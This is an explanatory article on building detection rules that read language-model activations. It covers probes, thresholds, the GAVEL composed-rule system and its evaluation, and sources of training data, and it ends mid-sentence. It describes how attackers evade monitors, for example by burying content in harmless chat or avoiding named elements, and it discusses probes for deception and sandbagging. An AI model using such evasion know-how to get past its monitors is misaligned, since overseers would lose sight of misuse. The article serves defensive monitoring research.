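# Detection Engineering for Rules That Read Model Activations

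## Background: detection rules, activations and probes

Detection engineering is writing, testing and maintaining the rules that computer systems use to raise alarms. It comes from computer security, where a rule usually searches logs or network traffic for signs of a break-in. Researchers have recently begun to write similar rules for large language models. These rules check the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, and raise an alert when they indicate some concept or behaviour, such as a threat or help with a cyberattack. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models its rule syntax on the formats that security teams use.

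### Rules in a security operations centre

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. The machines log far more program starts, logons and file changes than anyone could read, so software filters the records first. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) describes a detection rule as a standing query. Software compares every new log record with a pattern and adds an alert to a queue when a record matches. An analyst then decides whether the alert is an attack. One measured centre received tens of thousands of alerts a day.

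Sigma is a common format for such rules. A Sigma rule is a text file written in YAML, a plain layout of named fields. Products that store and search logs each have their own query language, such as Splunk's SPL or Microsoft's KQL, so a converter must translate the rule into the language a team uses before it can run. This lets one author publish a rule for users of many products.

The rule below comes from SigmaHQ, the main public collection. It concerns certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates. Certutil can also turn any file into Base64 text, which helps an intruder disguise data before stealing it.

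| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `title`, `description` | Certutil used to encode a file | Explains the alert to the analyst |
| `id` | A unique identifier | Stays the same if someone renames or moves the file |
| `tags` | `attack.t1027` and others | Links the rule to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods |
| `logsource` | `process_creation`, `windows` | Limits the rule to records of programs starting on Windows |
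| `selection_img` | `Image` ends with `\certutil.exe`, or `OriginalFileName` is `CertUtil.exe` | Identifies the program |
| `selection_cli` | `CommandLine` contains `-encode` | Identifies what the program was asked to do |
| `condition` | `all of selection_*` | Requires both selections to match |
| `falsepositives` | Legitimate use of the encode function | Warns the analyst about harmless matches |
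| `level` | `medium` | Gives the severity |

A summary of the format by the SANS Internet Storm Center adds a `status` field, which lets users separate experimental rules from the rest.

The rule uses its two selections and its condition to match events. The selections contain three predicates, each either true or false: the program's file name (P1), its original name (P2) and the `-encode` option (P3). Sigma joins the entries of a list like the one in `selection_img` with OR, and this condition joins the two selections with AND, so the rule fires when (P1 OR P2) AND P3 is true. If an intruder copies certutil to `update.exe`, P1 is false, but P2 is still true because the copy keeps the original name in its metadata. Running certutil to compute a file's checksum makes P1 true but P3 false, so the rule doesn't fire. The rule does fire when an administrator encodes a file for a good reason,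 and the analyst has to recognise that the activity is legitimate.

Detection methods differ in what they compare an event with. Signature detection looks for the pattern of a known threat. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a signature for an email attachment called `freepics.exe`, which an attacker can evade by renaming the file `freepics2.exe`. Anomaly detection compares activity with a profile of what is normal and flags large departures. It can catch new attacks, but it also flags harmless activity that is missing from the profile, such as a monthly maintenance job that did not run while the system was building it.

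Behavioural detection looks for actions that many intruders take, whatever software they use. *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* (Strom, Battaglia and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Windows task scheduler, `schtasks.exe`. Administrators run it too, so its appearance proves little. A behavioural rule looks at the context, such as a command that schedules a task on another machine, followed by an unfamiliar program starting there. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses "behaviour-based" differently, for a detector that spends 12 hours learning what is normal for each user or machine and then flags departures. NIST would class that as anomaly detection. The certutil rule is partly a signature and partly behavioural detection in MITRE's sense, because it compares strings that describe an action any intruder on a Windows machine could take.

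Machine learning has not replaced written rules. Long and Evans, in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), attribute this to people being able to read the expertise in a rule and adjust the rule gradually as conditions change.

### The life of a rule

Descriptions of how a rule is born and dies differ in detail. The security company NVISO sets out six stages in NVISO's *Detection Engineering*:

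1. Requirement gathering: the team decides which threat to detect, how urgent it is and what would count as success.
2. Design: an engineer picks the logs and fields to use, and thinks through edge cases and likely evasions.
3. Development: the engineer writes and documents the rule.
4. Testing and deployment: the team replays or simulates an attack, reduces false alarms and releases the rule.
5. Monitoring: the team reviews the alerts, adjusts thresholds and filters, and retires rules that no longer justify their upkeep.
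6. Continuous testing: automated checks and simulated attacks confirm that the rule still works.

The scheme has no separate stage for retiring a rule, which may happen during monitoring. It is a practitioners' convention, and there is little research on its early stages. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) cite earlier advice to test a rule on malicious and harmless samples, run it over historical harmless data and deploy it in steps. They knew of no previous academic study of how engineers come to write a rule.

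### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer draws on the tokens so far and adds its results to each token's vector. This running sum is the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) calls the standard place to read a model's internal state. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

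An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes inside one layer for one token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's residual-stream vector. A message of 100 tokens therefore yields 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. The numbers are unlabeled, but they are useful for detection because texts that share a property often produce activations that lie near each other and apart from those of other texts.

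A probe is a small classifier that learns to find such a region. Its simplest form, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. A large positive weight means that a high value at that position counts towards the property. Alain and Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a neural network had computed. In the image classifiers they examined, linear probes separated the classes better at deeper layers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the later shift from using probes for diagnosis to using them for safety monitoring, including detecting deceptive intent and high-stakes conversations.

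Probes are attractive for monitoring because they need little extra compute. A text monitor uses a second language model to read the first model's inputs and outputs. A probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed, so it can score every token as the model runs. However, a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property it is meant to detect. Bajwa and Poesio cite work in which probes for truth failed on simple negations, which suggests that the probes had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

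A concept vector is a direction in activation space that stands for a property. The usual recipe takes a set of activations that have the property and a set that lack it, averages each set and subtracts:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The mean of the activations with the property is μ⁺, and the mean of those without it is μ⁻. The score of a new activation x is v · x, which grows as x moves in the direction of v.

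A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose three threatening texts produce the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), and three harmless texts produce (1, 2), (2, 0) and (3, 1). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 1), so the concept vector, which is the difference between them, is (3, 1). The first threatening text scores 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13, and the other two score 18 and 20. The harmless texts score 5, 6 and 10. A new text with the activation (4, 2) scores 14, which is within the range of the threatening texts.

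Logistic regression, the other common method, repeatedly adjusts its weights until they separate the two sets as well as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark explain why its results can differ from those of the difference of means. The training statements may vary both in truth and in a second property whose direction is not at right angles to that of truth. Logistic regression then tilts its weights to cancel the interference from the second property, while the difference of means still runs from the average false statement to the average true one. The tilt helps on new data that resemble the training set, and for that case Marks and Tegmark add a similar correction to their own probe, using the covariance of the data. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better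 at detecting sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong.

### Thresholds and error rates

Someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the rule fires, before scores can trigger alerts. In the two-dimensional example, 12 is a natural choice because it is halfway between the two groups' average scores. In real data the two groups' scores overlap, as they do in the invented example below, which uses an imaginary threat probe with scores from 0 to 1.

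| Message | Score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for money, with a threat of violence | 0.95 | Yes |
| Threat to publish private photographs | 0.90 | Yes |
| Villain's lines for a stage play | 0.80 | No |
| Politely worded extortion letter | 0.70 | Yes |
| Warning to a witness to keep silent | 0.60 | Yes |
| Solicitor's final notice about a bill | 0.40 | No |
| Threat in coded language | 0.30 | Yes |
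| Storm warning | 0.20 | No |
| Complaint to a restaurant | 0.10 | No |
| Cake recipe | 0.05 | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, the rule flags four of the five harmful messages and one of the five harmless ones. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 80 per cent, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 20 per cent. Together, these rates are the rule's operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false alarm but cuts the true-positive rate to 40 per cent. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every harmful message but doubles the false-positive rate to 40 per cent. The villain's lines are a hard negative, a harmless example that closely resembles a harmful one. Any threshold that excludes them also misses the extortion letter and the two harmful messages below it.

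AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The table gives 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, and the harmful message scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC suits comparisons between probes because thresholds do not carry over. Bajwa and Poesio point out that logistic-regression scores centre on zero but raw mean-difference scores do not, and that a threshold from one data set may not fit another. A deployed rule still needs a threshold, which AUROC does not provide.

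In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI built a probe for their model Beam. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation traces, where a trace is the record of a whole session with an AI agent. At that threshold, the probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks in the test data, compared with 72.7 per cent for a text monitor. A chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a trace, so these detection rates are not measured in the same units as the 5 per cent limit, which applies to whole traces. The harmless traces were also deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on everyday traffic could well be lower.

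### What determines whether a rule fires

Software applies an ordinary Sigma rule to each record separately, and the rule's text alone determines whether the record matches. A change in logging may remove records the rule needs, but a given record will produce the same result next year as today unless someone edits the rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could therefore use revision history alone to reconstruct how rules had narrowed.

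An activation rule can look much the same when written down. Undercurrent, Khatri's software for running probes on live models, uses a YAML configuration file. One example specifies layer 16, the residual stream, the last token of the prompt and a toxicity probe. But the activations the probe reads depend on the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as well as on the user's message. If the developer changes the weights, the same message produces different activations, and the same probe and threshold may give a different result.

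In the two-dimensional example, suppose an update swaps the two coordinates of every activation. Any real update would change activations in a much less tidy way.

| Text | Activation before | Score, old vector (3, 1) | Activation after | Score, old vector (3, 1) | Score, new vector (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | (4, 1) | 13 | (1, 4) | 7 | 13 |
| Threat | (5, 3) | 18 | (3, 5) | 14 | 18 |
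| Threat | (6, 2) | 20 | (2, 6) | 12 | 20 |
| Harmless | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| Harmless | (2, 0) | 6 | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 3) | 6 | 10 |

Before the update, all three threats scored above the threshold of 12. After the update, only one did, although the model still separated threats from harmless texts as well as before. Computing the concept vector from the new activations restores the original scores exactly.

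Experiments on real models show the same pattern, though less consistently. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and retested the same probes after the models were updated. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in a little under half of the cases. Storing the weights at lower precision rarely lowered it that much. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the activations still held most of the information but represented it differently from how the old probes had learned to read it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss after fine-tuning a model's refusals.

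Text monitors are easier to move between models than activation rules, because they read only prompts and outputs. In GAVEL, for example, teams can share the rules and example texts, but each team has to run the texts through its own model to collect activations and then train the detector on those activations.

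## How an activation rule is built

GAVEL trains a detector to recognise general units of behaviour, such as making a threat or discussing tax, and separately specifies which combinations of those units should raise an alert. Most activation monitors combine these two steps. Rozenfeld and colleagues, who presented GAVEL at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, call the units cognitive elements. In their slides, they argue that datasets labelled "harmful" and "harmless" are too coarse because harmful behaviour emerges from combinations of smaller patterns. For example, a detector trained on a broad collection of hate speech may also flag harmless discussion of ethnic cultures.

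### Choosing elements and writing the predicate

A rule writer starts with one concrete violation. Rozenfeld and colleagues give "automation of a financial scam over the phone" as a suitable scope and "all phone scams" as too broad. The writer then picks a few activities or topics that the violation involves and joins them in a predicate. Rozenfeld and colleagues use a vocabulary of 23 such elements.

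| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Directives to the user | Buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
| Tasks | Create content; build trust; craft an SQL (database) query |
| Behaviours | Engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; masquerade as human; be sycophantic; be conspiratorial |
| Topics | Taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnoracial identity |

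Nine rules, one for each kind of misuse in the evaluation, draw on this vocabulary.

| Misuse | Predicate |
|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) |
| SQL injection (attacking a database through malformed queries) | Craft SQL query AND incorrect SQL syntax |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiratorial AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR sycophantic) |
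| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Racist content | Create content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics |
| Tax authority scam | Threaten AND taxation |
| Romance scam | Engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) |
| E-commerce scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any directive |

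Each rule also specifies an action. The system can stop the model, replace its output with a prepared reply, or steer its activations away from the behaviour. Some rules in the slides only raise an alert. The evaluation covers only detection, not these actions.

Even a short rule's formula may not match its readable version. In the paper's phishing rule, the readable version lists a directive to "grant" (element 5), but the formula uses element 6, "provide or give". An email asking its reader to approve a sign-in would satisfy the readable version but might not satisfy the formula. A test with one example of each directive would catch this small error.

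### Training the element detector

For each element, the team collects short texts that display it. Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 300 texts per element and used 80 per cent of them for training. The texts for "threaten" include "You will regret this unless you pay me."

The team wrapped each text in an instruction, such as "Think about making threats while revising the following", and saved the activations of the tokens that the monitored model generated in response. They did this because they found that running the plain texts through the model gave activations only weakly tied to the intended element. Detectors trained on the instructed revisions classified elements more accurately than detectors trained on the plain texts, or on revisions made without naming the element.

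The wording of such instructions can matter more than any other choice. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had received an honest or a dishonest instruction before a simple factual statement. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' AUROC on held-out deception data, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the set of facts. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0 per cent. GAVEL inserts the element's name into its instruction, so renaming "threaten" to "intimidate" and collecting the activations again would produce a somewhat different detector.

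Naming the element also creates a mismatch between training and deployment. The training activations come from a model that has just been told to think about threats, whereas the deployed model is simply holding a conversation. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) avoids this mismatch by never naming the concept to the monitored model. It trains on pairs of texts with the same sentence structure, one with the concept and one without, and uses between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept, far more than GAVEL needs. No published experiment compares the two methods on the same concepts and the same live conversations, so it is not yet clear which to choose.

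Each layer of the model contains an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. GAVEL's detector uses the output of the attention step. Rozenfeld and colleagues compared four ranges of layers on Mistral-7B, an open model, and chose layers 13 to 26. They join the vectors from these 14 layers end to end, so a model with 4,096 numbers in each layer's vector gives 57,344 numbers per token.

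With attention outputs, the nine rules caught 95.5 per cent of misuse on average, against 82.3 per cent with feed-forward activations. About half of that gap comes from the racism rule, which caught 100 per cent with attention outputs and 31 per cent with feed-forward activations. Without that rule, the averages are 95 and 89 per cent. Attention outputs still look like the better choice for this detector, but their advantage is smaller across the other eight rules.

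A single small recurrent neural network then learns all the elements together. It reads its input in order, five tokens at a time, and keeps a running summary of what it has read. It outputs a separate probability for each element, so several can be high at once. Of the dialogues that Rozenfeld and colleagues analysed, 54 per cent contained tokens with more than one active element.

Training, however, labels every text with exactly one element. "You will regret this unless you pay me" is labeled only as a threat, although it also tells someone to hand over money. Some examples therefore train the network to treat a directive as absent when it is present. The recipe also includes no ordinary text, which its designers present as a saving in effort. As a result, the network probably gets little training in giving every element a low score, as it should for most conversations.

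### From token scores to an alert

The rule engine marks an element as present once its probability crosses that element's threshold anywhere in a window of recent tokens. In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation. At each new token, the engine checks every predicate against the elements marked so far.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a bank's customers, sees a draft, and then asks for a link and a form. The detections below are invented.

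| Model's output | Elements detected | Elements in the window | Phishing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about who will receive the email | None | None | False |
| An opening about unusual account activity | Create content | Create content | False |
| A line telling the reader to click a button | Click or enter | Create content; click or enter | True |
| A form for the reader's card number | Provide or give; personal information | All four | True |

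The rule fires at the third row, before the model has written the form. An analyst can see which elements caused the alert and which words triggered them. If the user had asked how to change a password and the model had answered "click Settings", only "click or enter" would be present and the rule would not fire. But a charity's newsletter with a donation link would satisfy the predicate, because nothing in it refers to deception.

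Because elements stay marked throughout the long window, a user can't hide a phishing email by surrounding it with pages of harmless chat. But false detections stay marked too. Suppose the network wrongly detects "click or enter" in one in every 2,000 five-token segments. A conversation of 2,000 tokens has 400 segments, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 18 per cent. The window also discards timing, so a request for a blog post at the start and a question about personal data an hour later satisfy the phishing rule just as a single email combining them would.

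Concepts fade within a text. Abdelwahab and colleagues followed a probe for ambition through a story, word by word, and its score rose when a sentence implied ambition and fell once the story moved on. Rozenfeld and colleagues allow for shorter windows and suggest that these may suit some behaviours better. A rule's documentation should state the window length, since the same predicate with a different window is in effect a different rule. Timing also complicates NOT, which the syntax permits but none of the nine rules uses. A rule for "threaten AND NOT fiction" could fire on a villain's first line, before the model had written anything that marked the text as fiction.

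A true-or-false result gives an operator nothing to adjust except the thresholds of individual elements. For rules joined by AND, GAVEL therefore also defines a continuous score, the geometric mean of the element probabilities. With k required elements:

S = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

For two elements with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the score is √0.72, or about 0.85. With 0.9 and 0.1, it is √0.09, or 0.30. An ordinary average would give 0.85 and 0.50, so the geometric mean lowers the score much more when an element is missing.

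The penalty for one weak element shrinks as a rule gets longer. A rule with four elements at 0.9 and one at 0.1 scores about 0.58, nearly twice the score of the two-element rule with the same weak element. Rules of different lengths therefore need different thresholds. The published formula also doesn't specify how to score an OR. Taking the highest probability among the alternatives would be a natural choice.

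### How well the rules worked

To test the nine rules, Rozenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 150 misuse conversations for each category and GPT-5 check them. They set aside 50 of each 150 to choose thresholds. For each category they also generated 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects, such as questions about the history of an ethnic group for the racism rule. Each conversation had 7 to 18 exchanges.

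The baselines included commercial moderation services, a safety model that reads text (Llama Guard 4), methods that steer or retrain the monitored model, and an activation classifier trained directly on the misuse categories. The table gives results on Mistral-7B. The last two columns come from 1,000 general conversations, split between the UltraChat and DialogSum datasets.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average true-positive rate | False positives, related conversations | False positives, UltraChat | False positives, DialogSum |
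|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Activation classifier per category | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RepBending (retrains the model to refuse) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| CAST (projects activations onto a direction) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

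Several of these comparisons provide little evidence about activation rules. OpenAI's service detected none of the three kinds of scam, but it is a general moderation filter for content such as hate and self-harm. RepBending is a defence rather than a detector, so the team scored it by whether the model refused to repeat a harmful prompt.

The activation classifier comes closest to GAVEL. Its average false-positive rate on the related conversations is 0.07, clearly worse than GAVEL's, but the rate for phishing is 0.35 and the average over the other eight categories is only 0.035. The two methods also differ in more than the size of their concepts. The classifier trained on about 9,000 malicious dialogues fed directly into the model, without the "think about" instruction that had improved GAVEL's elements, so part of GAVEL's advantage may come from how it collects activations. Training the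 classifier with the same kind of instruction, and on harmless dialogues that resemble the malicious ones, would show how much combining elements adds.

The order reverses on general conversations, where GAVEL flagged 8.8 per cent of the UltraChat sample and the classifier flagged 3 per cent. This may be because four of the nine rules require "create content", and many of UltraChat's instructional conversations plausibly involve writing something. The lack of ordinary text in training may also explain the result. A service with heavy traffic couldn't send nearly one conversation in eleven to an analyst.

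Other results favour GAVEL more clearly. The same texts and rules also worked on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, with a newly trained detector for each model. Elements that the detector learned from English texts also worked in Spanish and Mandarin. In the four categories tested, the true-positive rate ranged from 0.83 to 0.98 across the three languages, and the false-positive rate never exceeded 0.02. The detector added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B took per token, an increase of less than 1 per cent.

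Rozenfeld and colleagues also compared GAVEL with GPT-4, a 2023 model, reading the conversations as text. Given the definitions behind the rules, GPT-4 caught 94 per cent of straightforward misuse on average, about the same as GAVEL. When attackers buried the harmful material in harmless chat, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 55 per cent for phishing and to zero for tax scams, while GAVEL's stayed at 86 per cent or above in every category. When attackers told the monitored model to avoid detection by using subtle language, GAVEL caught 71 per cent of tax scams and GPT-4 caught 91 per cent, but GAVEL did at least as well in the other categories.

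None of these attacks targeted the elements themselves. An attacker who knew the tax rule might avoid making a threat, for example by promising a refund instead. The team leaves this kind of attack to future work and argues that it would be hard because removing the elements weakens the scam. That argument is plausible for crude extortion but less so for a refund scam, which doesn't need a threat.

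### Where the reported numbers disagree

The paper has three sets of false-positive rates for the nine rules on Mistral-7B, one each in the main results, the experiment comparing attention outputs with feed-forward activations, and the comparison with GPT-4. The three sets differ most for the racism and e-commerce rules.

| Rule | Main results | Attention experiment | Comparison with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
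| Elections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Racism | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Tax authority | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E-commerce | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

If each rate comes from 500 conversations, the e-commerce rule raised about 70 false alarms in one experiment and at most two in another. Rozenfeld and colleagues don't mention this discrepancy, though they describe in an appendix how they set thresholds using the held-out misuse conversations and 20 verified dialogues per element.

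In the comparison with GPT-4, the true-positive rates match the main results in all nine categories, so the detector and thresholds were probably the same and the harmless conversations different. In the attention experiment, the rates don't match. The tax rule caught 94 per cent with no false alarms, against 86 per cent with 2 per cent false alarms in the main results. Raising or lowering one overall threshold can't improve both rates, so that experiment probably used another training run or a different mix of element thresholds. If it was another training run, retraining on the same texts can change a rule's false-positive rate by 14 percentage points, and a team should measure each trained detector rather than rely on published figures.

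Another reason for caution is that GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. A language model's threats, scams and newsletters tend to share a style, and a detector can do well on test data by learning that style. The team partly addressed this by testing on outside datasets. Its authoring tool generated elements and rules from descriptions of the datasets, and these rules caught 97 per cent of political-risk examples, 91 and 98 per cent of two kinds of hate speech, and 76 per cent of phishing examples. The phishing figure is well below the 95 per cent on the team's own conversations. The results don't include false-positive rates, so they don't show whether the generated rules were precise.

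The authoring tool has a similar weakness, because a misunderstanding in the user's initial description of the scenario would pass into both the rule and its tests. A chat agent asks for this description, and language models then write the rule, any missing elements and their training texts. Another model checks the output, and a parallel process writes synthetic conversations for testing. This could save days of work, but at least some of the test conversations should come from elsewhere. The released software also includes GAVEL Studio, an interactive editor for rules. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, which covers the system's presentation at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026, describes the system as still a research project.

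### How fine-grained elements should be

In Rozenfeld and colleagues' experience, elements that are too narrow force a rule to list every variant of hate speech, while elements that are too broad bring back the false positives of a general misuse detector.

The elections rule is an example of the second problem. It requires only content creation and electoral politics, so a neutral guide to polling stations would also satisfy it. When GPT-4 was given the definitions behind the rules, it caught 85 per cent of the propaganda but also flagged 30 per cent of the harmless election conversations. Without the definitions, it flagged none of the harmless conversations but caught only 66 per cent of the propaganda. GAVEL flagged only 1 or 2 per cent of the harmless conversations with nominally the same definition. Its detector may therefore have learned something narrower than the elements' names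 suggest, perhaps a partisan tone. That would improve precision, but the rule would then mislead analysts about what it detects. Adding an explicit element for partisan persuasion would bring the rule's text closer to its behaviour.

Research on deception gives independent evidence that more specific concepts help, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, along with seven control pairs, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe with a generic honest-or-deceptive instruction had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

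The best of the 23 probes was picked after the results were known, and a probe picked that way will usually beat a generic one partly by luck. The gains were also uneven. On a game in which the model had to persuade someone of a falsehood, the generic probe scored 0.984 and the best match added 0.001. On questions where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the score rose from 0.374, which is worse than guessing, to 0.697. Tests on synthetic data suggest that a team can get much of the benefit if it knows in advance which kind of deception it faces.

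These findings suggest a way to set the level of detail, although nobody has tested it as a procedure. A team can begin with a few broad elements and collect harmless conversations that satisfy the rule. If most of them lack a feature that the real violations have, the team should add that feature as an element, provided that two people reading the same text would usually agree on whether it is there. Elements that several rules can share are worth building, but an error in one affects every rule that uses it. For example, a poor detector for "create content" would affect four of the nine rules.

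### A Boolean rule or one learned probe

Joining elements with AND makes a rule more precise and less sensitive. If the detector wrongly reports each of three elements in 10 per cent of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent, it wrongly reports all three together in 0.1 per cent. But if it catches each element in 95 per cent of real cases, it catches all three in only 86 per cent. OR has the opposite effect. Seven directives with a 2 per cent error rate each would produce at least one false detection in 13 per cent of conversations. Real errors are rarely independent. A harmless discussion of threatening letters from a tax office contains both elements of the tax rule, so improving the detector will not remove that false positive.

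A single learned probe can combine faint signs of several elements into a clear case, while a Boolean rule discards each sign that falls below its threshold. A probe can also learn features that nobody thought to name. Broad probes can work well with suitable training data, as Reflection AI's detector for cyber misuse did. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. Composition can add little to a single probe when the training examples closely match the inputs the monitor will receive.

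The case for composed rules is more about maintenance than accuracy. An analyst can see why a rule fired, and an engineer can remove "click" from the phishing rule in a minute, without collecting data or training anything. Rozenfeld and colleagues describe this as updating safeguards without retraining the detector, which is true as long as the new rule uses existing elements. A new element requires its own texts and a retrained network. One network scores all the elements, and each element's texts serve as negative examples for the others, so adding "healthcare" could shift the scores for "threaten" and change when unedited rules fire.

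Their own extra test case required that kind of addition. To detect a model that covertly promotes a medical service while claiming to give neutral advice, they wrote the predicate `healthcare AND (deceptive OR promoting) AND (build trust OR role playing)`. It caught 73 per cent of 250 cases and flagged one of 100 harmless conversations, while GPT-4 caught 24 per cent and flagged none. Combining conditions suits a violation like this one, whose parts are harmless on their own and easy to name.

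Deception in general has no such agreed list of parts, so a set of learned probes for particular kinds of deception is a more natural design. A team could also feed the element probabilities into a small learned classifier, which would keep the named elements and learn a weight for each. But engineers would then have to retrain the classifier to change the policy, and analysts would have to interpret weights instead of reading a predicate.

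## Where training examples come from and how to record it

Composed rules and single learned probes both depend on their training examples, and the positive and negative examples can differ in ways nobody intended. If one colleague writes all the threats and another writes all the harmless letters, the detector may learn to tell the two writers apart. A test on more text from the same two people would not reveal the mistake.

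### Five sources and their false cues

| Source | Main attraction | What a probe may learn by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by a language model | Cheap and easy to vary | Stock words that the generator uses for one class |
| Cases written by experts | Realistic attacks and close harmless counterparts | The experts' style, if the harmless examples come from elsewhere |
| User traffic with personal details removed | Resembles what the rule will read | The product the text came from, or marks left by the scrubbing |
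| Public benchmarks | Free and already labelled | The phrasing of one dataset, or clues to the label |
| The monitored model's own outputs | Activations resemble those in use | The instruction that produced the behaviour |

The false cues for experts and user traffic are inferences from how people produce such data. Experiments support the other three.

Teams often mix sources. For the cyber-misuse probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, security experts curated both the attack prompts and harmless look-alikes, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Because experts curated both groups, a probe can't easily separate them by author. The training data also included synthetic conversations and scrubbed user traffic, and the test traffic came from a different Google product.

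User traffic supplies plenty of harmless examples but few harmful ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies this imbalance on spam and honesty tasks. When only one to ten harmful examples were available, probes trained with many harmless examples did better on average than probes trained with equal numbers of each. Adding harmful examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probe worse.

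A monitored model rarely misbehaves unprompted, so researchers usually instruct it to, and the probe can then detect the instruction instead of the misbehaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points. Sandbagging probes scored 0.89 with that text present, but only 0.51, about chance, on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. These two scores come from different models as well as different text, so the missing text may not explain the whole gap.

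Staged scenarios can add another false cue. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) applied a probe for test-like prompts to several deception datasets. The probe classed all of an insider-trading dataset and 94 per cent of a sandbagging dataset as test-like. It also tended to rate scripted conversations in which the model deceived someone as more test-like than honest ones, so a deception probe trained on these conversations might partly detect artificiality.

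The labels on staged behaviour can be wrong too. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that existing models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. A false answer from such a model may be an ordinary error mislabelled as a lie.

### Building a synthetic dataset

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, describe in detail how they made model-written training data. They wanted a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations that could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so they divided the work into steps:

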